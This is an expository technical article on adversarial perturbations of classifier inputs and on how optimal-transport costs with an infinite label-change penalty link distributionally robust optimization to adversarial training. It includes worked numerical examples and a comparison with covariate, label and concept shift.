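# Adversaries that perturb inputs but not labels, and the transport costs that encode them

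## What is an adversary that changes inputs but not labels?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and non-spam. An adversary that changes inputs but not labels is an imagined attacker who can alter the classifier's inputs, usually by a small amount, but cannot change their labels, which are the correct answers. Researchers use this attacker to measure how badly a classifier can fail and to train classifiers that fail less often. Optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, can also describe this attacker by assigning a finite cost to moving an input and an infinite cost to changing a label.

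The idea came from a discovery about image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it choose another class. They found one for every picture they tried, and the altered picture, which they called an adversarial example, was hard to tell from the original. In one set of examples, the network classified altered pictures of very different things as ostriches. Random noise that left handwritten digits hardly readable still allowed correct classification about half the time, while purpose-built changes about sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero.

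Later attacks took place in the physical world. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, mention stickers that mislead stop-sign recognition, eyeglasses that defeat face recognition, and voice commands that people cannot hear. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces the basic phenomenon with an image of a panda that a network identifies correctly and a copy that looks identical to people but that the network gets wrong.

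### Loss, distance and the game

Each example is a pair z = (x, y). The features x are the input written as a vector, such as the brightness of every pixel, and the label y is the class to predict. A classifier has adjustable parameters θ, and its loss L(θ; x, y) is small when it puts high probability on the right class and large when it does not. Ideally, θ would minimise the expected loss over the distribution P from which examples come. P is unknown, so in practice training minimises the average loss over the available examples, called the empirical risk.

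Calling an alteration small requires a distance between inputs. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a handwritten digit has 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If all 784 pixels shift by 0.3, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.3, but the ℓ2 distance is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. If a single black pixel turns white instead, both distances equal 1.

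Szegedy and colleagues looked for changes with a small ℓ2 distance. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used ℓ∞ in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that a digital image already discards differences below the precision of its pixels, so a classifier should not respond when every pixel changes by less than that. They also used a linear model to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε, with its sign matched to the weight's, changes the output by εmn. This grows with n while the ℓ∞ distance stays at ε, so invisible changes to thousands of pixels add up to a large change in the output.

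Goodfellow and colleagues then trained networks on altered inputs, which cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and noted that one could see the procedure as a game against an adversary. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this game at the centre. For every input x they allow a set of altered inputs, the perturbation region U(x), typically all x′ within some distance ε of x. The number ε is the budget. Adversarial training means solving

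min over θ of E[ max over x′ in U(x) of L(θ; x′, y) ],

where the expectation E runs over examples (x, y) drawn from P.

In this formula, the adversary takes a model and one example and searches the region for the x′ with the largest loss. The expectation averages these worst losses over all examples, and the outer minimisation picks the parameters with the lowest average. The adversary moves second, knowing θ, and attacks each example separately. The loss at x′ still uses the original label y because the formula assumes that changing the input does not change its label.

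A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when the adversary may replace each input x with anything in its perturbation region. Because that region includes x itself, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and it may be far lower. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, an ordinary network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had a clean accuracy of 99.2%. A simple one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. After adversarial training, accuracy was 98.8% on clean inputs and 89.3% under the most effective attack they tried. CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was much harder. Adversarial training there gave an accuracy of 87.3% on clean inputs and 45.8% under attack, with a budget of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

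An attack that misses the worst x′ makes a classifier look more robust than it is. The same CIFAR10 network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack, and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower the measured figure further.

### Why the label stays put

The attack happens at test time, when the classifier has been trained and is in use. The attacker controls only the input. The label is the true answer, which someone could use to judge the output, and it isn't part of the input. A person who puts stickers on a stop sign changes the picture that reaches a car's camera, but the sign still means stop.

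Keeping the original label relies on the empirical assumption that the perturbation leaves the content of the input alone. Szegedy and colleagues stated this assumption openly, writing that imperceptibly tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class" of an image. Few people would object when the changes are invisible, but nobody checks the assumption for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to a learner that can request labels for new points, except that a simple rule copies each label from a nearby point instead of asking a human. The rule becomes less reliable as the region of allowed perturbations grows, because some inputs in a large region may deserve a different label.

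An adversary that changes only inputs differs from one that corrupts training labels, for example by marking some cats as dogs before training. Statisticians have studied tampering of this second general kind for decades. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes models in which part of the data comes from an arbitrary contaminating distribution, and others in which points from an arbitrary distribution replace a fraction of the observed ones. A defender facing corrupted labels distrusts the training data and aims to do well on uncorrupted data later, whereas a defender facing a feature-only adversary, as in adversarial training, trusts the training data, including the labels, and worries about future inputs. There is no reason to expect a defence against one of these attackers to work against the other.

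### Moving piles of sand

The game above handles examples one at a time, while optimal transport handles the whole distribution at once. Its history begins in 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) replaces the pile and the ditch with two probability distributions. The sand represents probability, one unit in total, and more of it lies where outcomes are more likely.

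A plan for moving the sand is called a coupling. When each distribution sits on finitely many points, a coupling is a table with a row for every starting point and a column for every destination. Each entry gives the amount of sand that travels between the two. Every row must add up to the sand available at that starting point, and every column to the sand required at that destination. A plan may split the sand from one point among several destinations, which Monge's version did not allow. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich introduced splitting in the twentieth century.

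Moving one unit of sand from z to z′ has a transport cost c(z, z′). The cost of a plan is the sum of the table's entries, each multiplied by its transport cost. Suppose half the sand lies at 0 on a line and half at 10, the target has half at 1 and half at 10, and the transport cost is the distance moved. Moving the heap at 0 to 1 and leaving the heap at 10 alone costs ½ × 1 = 0.5. Moving the heap at 0 to 10 and the heap at 10 to 1 costs ½ × 10 + ½ × 9 = 9.5. The lowest cost of any plan is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which here is 0.5. Computer scientists also know it as the earth mover's distance, a name that *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) calls apt.

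The Wasserstein distances form a family. For W_p, one finds the transport plan that minimizes the average p-th power of the distance moved, then takes the p-th root of that average. In the example, W_1 is 0.5 and W_2 is √0.5, or about 0.71. The limiting case, W_∞, is the longest distance any mass moves under the plan that makes this distance as short as possible. In the example, it is 1.

Given a distance between distributions, one can define a ball that contains every distribution within a given radius of the data. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) points out that Wasserstein balls include distributions that put probability on points absent from the data. This makes them suitable for studying adversarial inputs, because an adversarial picture is one that the dataset does not contain. Several older measures of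 difference, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, work well only when the set of possible points stays the same, so that one reweights the examples already present.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the decision that does best under the worst distribution in such a set. Here, it chooses θ to minimise the largest expected loss over all distributions in the ball. Kuhn and colleagues describe DRO as a blend of stochastic programming, which relies on a single known distribution, and robust optimization, which drops probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome. Histories of DRO usually start with Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. DRO's pessimism suits an attack that has yet to happen. Records that are already corrupted call for a different approach, and Kuhn and colleagues note that many estimators from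 robust statistics arise from optimising under the best distribution in the set.

### From the pile back to the single example

A theorem in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) connects the two pictures. Under mild conditions, the worst expected loss among all distributions within W_∞ distance ρ of the data equals the average, over the data points, of the largest loss within distance ρ of each point. If no probability mass may move farther than ρ, the mass from each data point stays within distance ρ of it, though it may be spread out. Its average loss cannot exceed the largest loss in that neighbourhood, and the adversary reaches that maximum by moving all the mass to the worst spot. Capping the longest distance moved therefore gives the adversary of Mądry and colleagues, with ρ in the role of ε.

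A cap on the average transport cost gives a different adversary. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, the cost is the distance moved, and the average cost may be at most 0.1. The adversary could move every example by 0.1, or move one example by 100 and leave the other 999 where they are. So a limit on the average does not by itself guarantee that each altered input resembles its original, which was the reason for keeping the label.

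Peyré's theorem lets mass move in any direction that the chosen distance allows, which with labelled data can include moving from one class to another. *Adversarial flows* (2024) prevents this by using a transport distance that behaves like W_∞ for the features and is finite only if no mass moves between labels. It proves that DRO with this distance is equivalent to adversarial training. Sinha and colleagues impose the same restriction by including an infinite term in the transport cost for any change of label.

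Anyone who sets up such a model must make two choices before training. They hold the label fixed wherever x moves within its perturbation region, and they define that region by choosing which alterations the adversary may make, which distance to measure them by, and how large ε should be.

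## How does an infinite cost keep the labels fixed?

The transport cost that Sinha and colleagues use for turning one labelled example z = (x, y) into another, z′ = (x′, y′), is

c(z, z′) = c_x(x, x′) + ∞·1{y ≠ y′}.

The feature cost c_x depends only on the features, is never negative, and is zero when the features don't change. The symbol 1{y ≠ y′} equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. By convention ∞·0 = 0, so when the labels match, the second term vanishes and the total is c_x. When the labels differ, the total is infinite, however close x and x′ are. Sinha and colleagues call this the covariate-shift cost, since statisticians call features "covariates". García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, write the same cost as two cases, c_x for equal labels and infinity otherwise,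 which avoids the convention.

### Why no mass crosses between classes

Suppose there are two classes, cats and dogs. Sorting the rows (starting points) and columns (destinations) of a coupling by label divides the table into four blocks: cat to cat, dog to dog, cat to dog, and dog to cat. Every cost in the cat-to-dog and dog-to-cat blocks is infinite, so any positive entry there, however small, makes the coupling's total cost infinite. Any coupling with a finite total cost therefore has only zeros in those two blocks.

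The same reasoning works for continuous distributions, which can't be written as a finite table. *Adversarial flows* proves this by contradiction. If the label-changing moves had positive total probability, the cost would be infinite.

The class proportions therefore cannot change or, as Kim and Kwon put it, the adversary is not allowed to attack the class distribution. All the mass that starts as cats ends as cats, and no mass from other classes becomes cats. If 60% of the original examples are cats, then 60% of the altered ones are too. A distribution with 61% cats is at an infinite distance from the original, because every transport plan between them has infinite cost.

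The cost also splits into separate problems. Write μ_i for the part of the original distribution with label i, and ν_i for the same part of the altered one. Then

C(μ, ν) = Σ_i C(μ_i, ν_i),

where each term on the right is the lowest cost of turning μ_i into ν_i when only c_x counts. This works because the cat-to-cat and dog-to-dog blocks share no rows or columns, so one can find the cheapest plan for each without looking at the other. A limit ρ on the total cost does not split in this way. It applies to the sum, and the adversary may spend all of it on cats.

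### Four points on a line

Four examples lie on a line, each with weight ¼. The points at −2 and −1 belong to class −, and those at 1 and 2 belong to class +. The cost c_x is the squared distance. Suppose the adversary wants class − to be at −2 and 0 instead, with class + unchanged. The transport costs per unit of mass are as follows.

| From | to −2, class − | to 0, class − | to 1, class + | to 2, class + |
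|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, class − | 0 | 4 | ∞ | ∞ |
| −1, class − | 1 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1, class + | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 1 |
| 2, class + | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 0 |

The optimal plan moves the point at −1 to 0 and leaves the others in place, at a cost of ¼ × 1 = 0.25. Moving −2 to 0 and −1 to −2 would produce the same distribution at a cost of ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25.

Now suppose the adversary leaves all four points in place and relabels the one at −1 as class +. Class − would then hold a quarter of the mass instead of half, so the cost is infinite. An adversary with a large enough budget could move that point to one million while keeping its label, at a cost of about 250 billion. But no finite budget would allow the relabelling unless a finite label cost κ replaced ∞.

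### Three prices for moving features

The formula leaves c_x open. Squared distance makes short moves cheap and long moves expensive, but rules none out. The 0–∞ cost does rule moves out:

c_x(x, x′) = 0 if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and ∞ otherwise,

where d is the chosen distance and ε the budget for a single input. Moves within the budget are free and longer ones are impossible. Kim and Kwon call it the most popular choice. They also study the cost (d/ε)^p, which for p = 2 is the squared distance measured in units of ε. Raising a number below 1 to a high power brings it close to 0, while a number above 1 grows without limit, so a larger p makes the power cost look more like the 0–∞ cost. Here are the prices when ε = 1.

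| Distance moved | p = 2 | p = 10 | p = 100 | 0–∞ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 2.59 | 13,781 | ∞ |

The power cost and the 0–∞ cost agree in the limit except at a distance of exactly ε, where the power cost is 1 for every p and the 0–∞ cost is 0. Kim and Kwon prefer the power cost for their statistical results because the jump in the 0–∞ cost can make the robust error unstable when the data shift slightly.

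### Back to ordinary adversarial training

With the 0–∞ cost, the total cost of a plan is either zero or infinite. It is zero if all the mass keeps its label and moves no farther than ε. The transport budget ρ therefore has no effect, and a ρ of 0.001 permits the same altered distributions as a ρ of 1,000. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) state that an attack is feasible only if the W_∞ distance between μ_i and ν_i is at most ε for every label i.

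As in Peyré's theorem, the adversary does the most damage by moving every x to a worst point within ε, here keeping its label the same. For every θ, the worst expected loss over distributions therefore equals the average of the worst losses at each point, and minimising it over θ is ordinary adversarial training.

For example, with the four points, take a classifier that answers − below 0 and + above 0, and count an input at exactly 0 as an error for either class. With ε = 1, the adversary can move the points at −1 and 1 to 0, but not those at −2 and 2. Searching over distributions and checking the points one by one both give a worst error of 50%. With ε = 0.9, no point can be moved to 0, so the worst error is zero.

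The adversary can send every x to a worst point only if one exists. A continuous loss on a closed, bounded region of ordinary space always has a maximum. If the region excluded its boundary, or if the loss dropped suddenly where it would otherwise peak, the adversary might get arbitrarily close to the worst value without reaching it. The two worst cases could still be equal, but no single attack would achieve them.

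For the expected loss after an attack to be defined, the rule that sends each x to its x′ must also be measurable, meaning regular enough that the probability of x′ landing in any given region is defined. This is easy to satisfy for a finite dataset, where one can pick a worst point for each example. For continuous distributions, García Trillos and García Trillos warn that the largest loss near x, as a function of x, may not be measurable even when the classifier is. They give only an informal argument for the equivalence. *Adversarial flows* proves it for finite-dimensional features and a continuously differentiable loss by constructing a measurable rule for choosing the worst points.

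Kim and Kwon give sufficient conditions on the feature cost for a best robust classifier and a best attack to exist. The cost must be symmetric and be zero for a point that stays put, and moves of bounded cost that start in a bounded region must stay within some bounded region. The cost must also be lower semicontinuous, which means that if a sequence of moves approaches a limiting move, the limiting move costs no more than the sequence does in the long run. The 0–∞ cost is lower semicontinuous because moves of exactly ε have zero cost. If they had infinite cost while all shorter moves had zero cost, a sequence of zero-cost moves could approach one of infinite cost. In ordinary finite-dimensional space the 0–∞ cost meets all the conditions, so a best robust classifier and a best attack exist. The result covers all measurable classifiers that output class probabilities, so it does not guarantee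 a best set of weights for a particular neural network.

### A limit on each point or on the average

With squared distance, the limit ρ usually applies to the average cost. Setting ρ = ε² lets us compare this with a limit of ε on how far each point can move. If no point moves farther than ε, the average squared distance is at most ε², so the average-budget adversary can do everything the per-point adversary can. The reverse is false, because the average-budget adversary can move some points farther than ε by moving others less. The example with four points shows how much this difference can matter.

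Causing an error at −1 or 1 requires a move of length 1, which has a transport cost of 1 per unit of mass. At −2 or 2, it requires a move of length 2, which has a transport cost of 4 per unit of mass. Each pair of points holds half the mass. An adversary whose budget limits the average transport cost attacks the points at −1 and 1 first, then uses any remaining budget on the points at −2 and 2.

| Limit ε on each point | Matching average limit ρ = ε² | Worst error, per-point limit | Worst error, average limit |
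|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0% | 49% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 50% | 93.75% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

In the top row, the per-point adversary may move all four points by 0.5, which achieves nothing because none of them reaches 0. The average-budget adversary leaves three points alone and uses its whole budget to move −1 to 0. When ρ = 1, moving both −1 and 1 to 0 uses 0.5 of the budget. The remaining 0.5 is enough to move an eighth of the total mass at a transport cost of 4 per unit, which brings the error to 62.5%. To do this, the adversary splits the points at −2 and 2, moving a quarter of the mass at each and leaving the rest. The split can be read as an attack that moves each of these two points with probability ¼.

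Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove that this strategy of moving the lowest-cost mass first is optimal in general. To maximise the probability of landing in a bad region, the adversary moves all the mass whose transport cost to the region is below a threshold set by the budget, none of the mass above it, and, if necessary, only part of the mass exactly at it. For counting errors, an average budget therefore behaves much like a larger per-point limit. With ρ = 0.5, the adversary causes a 50% error rate on the four points, the same as a per-point adversary with ε = 1, although the per-point limit corresponding to ρ = 0.5 is only about 0.71.

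The advantage depends on what the adversary is trying to increase. If the error count is replaced with a loss equal to x for class − and −x for class +, moving any point a given distance towards the other class adds the same amount to the loss, so concentrating the budget brings no gain. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can do no better under either limit than to shift every point by 0.5 towards the other class, which raises the average loss by 0.5.

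Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, use the covariate-shift cost to derive a formula that covers both situations when ε is small. The formula depends on how steeply the loss rises as each input moves. A per-point adversary raises the expected loss by about ε times the average steepness. An adversary with a limit on the average squared distance raises it by about ε times the root mean square of the steepness, which is larger than the average unless the steepness is the same everywhere. If half the inputs have steepness 0 and the other half 2, the increases are ε and about 1.41ε. The per-point adversary moves every input with nonzero steepness by the full ε, while the average-budget adversary moves each input in proportion to its steepness.

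Bai and colleagues then attacked networks from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers built to withstand per-point attacks on CIFAR10. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack, a standard set of per-point attacks, reduced mean accuracy to 57.66%. When the same budget instead limited the root-mean-square distance across images, an attack reduced mean accuracy to 45.46%. With an ℓ2 budget of 1/2, mean accuracy was 75.78% under AutoAttack and 61.69% under the attack with the root-mean-square limit.

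The attack worked this well only with a suitable loss. With a loss commonly used in per-point attacks, the average-budget attack in the ℓ∞ case left mean accuracy at 79.00%, well above the accuracy under AutoAttack. Such a loss still rewards changes to images that the network already gets wrong, which wastes the shared budget. Bai and colleagues set the loss to zero for those images, so the attack did not change them. All these figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracies.

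So a network with a good per-point score may be much weaker against attacks with an average budget of the same size. Further training can narrow the gap. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned RobustBench models against average-budget attacks. The models became more resistant to these attacks and kept their per-point robustness. The gains were smaller for models that had already been trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

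An average limit is useful for estimating how badly a classifier might do if future data differ somewhat from the training data. It less naturally describes an adversary who must keep every alteration too small to notice.

### From a limit to a penalty

Searching over all distributions within an average cost of ρ is hard to do directly. The usual remedy replaces the limit with a charge of γ per unit of transport cost. For an original example (x₀, y₀), Sinha and colleagues define the robust surrogate loss

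φ_γ(θ; x₀, y₀) = sup over x of [ L(θ; x, y₀) − γ c_x(x, x₀) ],

where "sup" means the maximum, or the value the expression approaches if it has no maximum. Under the full cost c, the search would run over both x and y. But any y other than y₀ carries a charge of γ × ∞, which makes the bracket −∞ for every positive γ, so such a label can never win. The search over labels drops out, and the infinity disappears from the formula along with it. A program that trains a classifier this way just leaves y₀ alone.

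The penalty gives an upper bound on the worst loss under the limit. By the definition of φ_γ, when mass moves from z to z′, the loss at z′ is at most φ_γ(z) + γ c(z, z′). Averaging over any plan whose cost is at most ρ gives an expected loss of at most E[φ_γ] + γρ. Since this holds for every γ, the worst expected loss is no larger than

inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E[φ_γ] },

where "inf" is the counterpart of "sup" for the lowest value.

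For the four points, we count errors and set ρ = 1 and γ = ¼. At −1 and 1, an error adds a loss of 1 and the transport penalty is ¼ × 1, so the surrogate is 0.75. At −2 and 2, the penalty is ¼ × 4 = 1, which cancels the loss and leaves 0. The average surrogate is 0.375, and adding γρ = 0.25 gives 0.625. This equals the 62.5% that the adversary achieved by attacking the points with the lowest transport cost first, so the bound is tight.

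The example also shows how the power cost approaches ordinary adversarial training. Kim and Kwon subtract the transport cost from the risk with a weight of 1. Suppose the cost is (d/ε)^p with ε = 1.5. An error counts for at most 1, so for any p the adversary gains only from moves shorter than ε. It therefore moves only the points at −1 and 1, for a net gain of 1 − (1/1.5)^p each. Averaged over all four points, the penalised error is about 0.278 for p = 2 and 0.491 for p = 10. As p grows, it approaches 0.5, the worst error under a per-point limit of 1.5.

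Strong duality means that the upper bound always equals the worst loss, as it did for the four points. Sinha and colleagues state it in their main text for continuous transport costs with finite values. Their own covariate-shift cost is infinite for every change of label, so that statement doesn't cover it, although they say their results carry over with minor modifications. Blanchet and Murthy require only that the cost be lower semicontinuous and the loss upper semicontinuous, which means that the loss may jump up at a limit point but not down. The loss in the four-point example is upper semicontinuous because an input at exactly 0 counts as an error.

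The infinite cost of changing a label is lower semicontinuous, because if two labels differ in the limit, they already differ late in the sequence, where the cost is also infinite. But the 2016 theorem of Blanchet and Murthy also assumes that costs are finite and that only staying put has zero cost. The 0–∞ feature cost violates both assumptions. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) follows their approach in a more general setting. It allows any lower semicontinuous cost with values from 0 to ∞ and requires only that staying put have zero cost, so it covers both the label cost and the 0–∞ feature cost.

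In that more general statement, *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* forbids moves of infinite cost even when γ = 0, because applying the convention ∞·0 = 0 to the penalty as well would leave relabelling unpenalised. For example, a classifier that answers + everywhere is wrong on half of the four points, however their features move. Every positive γ gives the correct surrogate average of 0.5. At γ = 0, unpenalised relabelling would let the adversary turn every example into class − and raise the average to 1. The lowest value over all γ would still be 0.5, because small positive penalties come arbitrarily close to it, but no γ would attain it.

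### Training with the penalty

To train a classifier, Sinha and colleagues repeatedly draw an example (x₀, y₀) and adjust x by gradient ascent, a series of small uphill steps, to make L(θ; x, y₀) − γ c_x(x, x₀) as large as they can. They then change θ slightly to reduce the loss at the altered input, still using the label y₀. With the steadily rising loss from before and γ = 1, the point at −1 moves to −0.5, where x − (x + 1)² is largest. All four points move by 0.5, so this penalty corresponds to a limit of ρ = 0.25 on the average squared distance. Halving γ doubles the movement to 1.

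For a neural network the first step could be difficult, because the loss may have many separate peaks. The squared ℓ2 distance helps if there is a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes with x. When γ is large enough compared with that limit, the curvature of the penalty outweighs that of the loss, so the loss minus the penalty has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. Sinha and colleagues prove that under these conditions training approaches a point where the slope of the penalised objective is zero, up to an error that depends on how accurately the first step finds the peak. Their implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

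A large γ means a weak adversary, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate amounts of robustness. It also requires a smooth loss. Many networks break this assumption because they use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, creating a kink at zero. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst alteration for such networks is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and they recommend smooth units. The 0–∞ cost provides no comparable help, because it is flat inside the perturbation region and adds no curvature to the loss.

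## Is this covariate shift in the usual sense?

This is not covariate shift in the usual sense, despite the name that Sinha and colleagues gave the cost. In the standard definition, which goes back to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira, the distribution of x changes between training and use, while the probability of each label given x stays the same. Suppose a clinic trains a classifier to detect a disease from age and blood tests, and a second clinic with older patients uses it. If patients with the same age and test results are equally likely to be ill at both clinics, this is covariate shift.

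One can split the probability of an example in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

Covariate shift changes P(x) and holds P(y | x) fixed. The infinite label cost instead holds the class proportions P(y) fixed and lets P(x | y), the distribution of x within each class, change. It places no direct restriction on P(y | x). *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) writes the distribution after an attack as the original P(y) times a new distribution of x for each label.

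*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kepplinger and Vidyashankar, 2026) discusses covariate shift alongside label shift, in which P(x | y) stays the same while the class proportions may change. During an epidemic, for example, more patients are ill, but the ill patients may look much as they did before. The infinite label cost does the reverse, since it keeps the class proportions fixed and lets P(x | y) change.

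| | What may change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | distribution of x | probability of each label given x |
| Label shift | class proportions | distribution of x within each class |
| Infinite label cost | distribution of x within each class | class proportions |

The literature often blurs the difference. The adversary in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021), which uses the same infinite label term, can change both the distribution of x and which labels go with which inputs. But the paper describes it as able to perturb only the distribution of x, which sounds like covariate shift.

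### Two counterexamples

In the earlier example, four equally weighted points lie at −2 and −1 in class − and at 1 and 2 in class +, and the feature cost is squared distance. The adversary moves the class − point from −1 to 1 and the class + point from 1 to −1. Each move covers a distance of 2 and has a cost of 4, so the average cost is ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 4 = 2.

Afterwards, each of the four positions still holds a quarter of the mass, so the distribution of x is unchanged. Each class also still holds half the mass. But the labels at −1 and 1 have swapped, so the probability of class + at −1 has gone from 0 to 1. Only P(y | x) has changed, and researchers call such a change concept shift. An adversary with an average budget of ρ = 2 can make this change.

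Now leave the points where they are and change their weights, from left to right, to 1/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 3/8. Every x keeps its label, so this is pure covariate shift. But class + has grown from half the mass to three quarters, so the transport cost is infinite. (The two points within each class still have equal weights, so this is also a label shift. The definitions overlap.)

A finite transport cost does not imply covariate shift, because the swap has a finite cost and is not covariate shift. The converse also fails, since the reweighting is covariate shift but has an infinite cost.

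### Which label goes with a moved input

The difference comes down to the label used in the loss. Suppose mass moves from x₀ to x′. Under covariate shift it takes on the labels that belong at x′, so its expected loss is

G(θ; x′) = E[ L(θ; x′, Y) | X = x′ ].

Under the infinite label cost, a point moved from x₀ to x′ keeps its old label y₀, and the loss is L(θ; x′, y₀). *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) studies an adversary that moves inputs under a squared-distance penalty, much like the adversary of Sinha and colleagues. But the 2022 adversary's gain at x′ depends only on the model and x′, not on a label carried over from x₀. This adversary does produce covariate shift in the usual sense, even though it moves points instead of reweighting them.

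If x determines the label, a classifier that gives every x its true label makes no errors under any covariate shift. But the feature-only adversary can cause the same classifier to make errors. After the swap, the rule "− below 0, + above" is wrong on half the mass.

Similarly, *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) shows that when labels are noisy, the true label probabilities minimise the expected log loss at each x, and therefore under every distribution of x. In linear regression with a correct model, the squared error on shifted data exceeds the unavoidable noise by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Covariate shift causes error that persists as n grows mainly when the model is too simple to represent the truth. Shimodaira's remedy was to weight each training example by the ratio of the new density at x to the old one. In the reweighted four-point example,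 those weights are ½ for class − and 1.5 for class +.

### When the two agree

Suppose every possible input has one true class, and no perturbation region crosses a true class boundary. An altered input then always belongs to the same class as the original, so its label is still correct and every attack is a covariate shift. But the adversary can carry out a covariate shift only if the class proportions stay the same and the moves fit its budget. Changing the weights of the four points to 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 meets both conditions. An eighth of the mass moves from −2 to −1 and another eighth from 2 to 1, for a transport cost of 0.25.

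If the true boundary lies at 0, a per-point budget below 1 keeps the region around each of the four points on that point's side of the boundary. An average budget doesn't guarantee this, however small it is. Moving 1% of the total mass from −1 to 0.5 has a transport cost of only 0.01 × 1.5² = 0.0225, and an adversary with a smaller budget can still move a smaller share of the mass across.

When labels are noisy, even tiny moves can change the probability of a class given x, which covariate shift holds fixed. Suppose half the mass is at x = 0 and half at x = 0.1, with both classes equally likely at each point. The adversary sees the label as well as x, so it can move all the class + mass to 0 and all the class − mass to 0.1. Half the mass moves by 0.1, for an average squared-distance cost of 0.005. The distribution of x stays the same, but the probability of class + rises from ½ to 1 at x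 = 0 and falls from ½ to 0 at x = 0.1.

The definition itself also has a problem. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out that a distribution determines P(y | x) only where it puts probability. If the point at −1 moves to −0.5, the original four points don't determine the correct label there. Whether the move counts as covariate shift therefore depends on a true labelling that has to come from outside the data. The same problem arises for almost every altered image in adversarial training.

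Chen and Xia propose a measure that avoids the gap. They first find a cheap transport plan from the old distribution of x to the new one, ignoring labels, and call its cost the covariate shift. They then compare the labels at the two ends of each move and call the average difference the concept shift. A term that discourages concentrated plans makes the best plan unique. For the four points one can leave that term out, use plain distance, and count two different labels as 1 apart:

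| Change | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Move −1 to −0.5, keeping its label | 0.125 | 0 |
| Swap the labels at −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reweight to 1/8, 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The measure can be applied to the new point at −0.5 without any outside labelling, and it detects the swap. But it also gives the reweighting some concept shift, even though the label probabilities at each point are unchanged, because a quarter of the mass has to move from class − positions to class + positions. So it also departs from the standard definition, much as the transport cost does.

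### Adversaries that hold the label probabilities fixed

One can guard against covariate shift in the standard sense by training against an adversary that reweights the data, but the adversary needs some restriction. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, study an adversary that reweights labelled examples (x, y) within an f-divergence ball, which limits how far the ratios of new to old weights may stray from 1. They prove that when the loss counts errors, training against this adversary just favours the classifier with the lowest ordinary error.

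The adversary moves weight from correct answers to wrong ones, and how much it can raise the error depends only on the share of answers that were wrong to begin with. For instance, if each weight can grow at most fourfold, an error of 5% becomes 20% and 10% becomes 40%. The ranking of classifiers therefore stays the same, except that the worst ones tie at 100%.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, restrict the adversary by holding P(y | x) fixed. (Duchi and Namkoong also co-wrote the paper that named the covariate-shift cost.) They want a model that works for every large enough group in the data, including groups that nobody has recorded. The adversary picks any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α₀ of the distribution of x, which means it can multiply the weight at any x by at most 1/α₀. The worst expected loss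 is

inf over η of { η + (1/α₀) E[ max(G(θ; X) − η, 0) ] },

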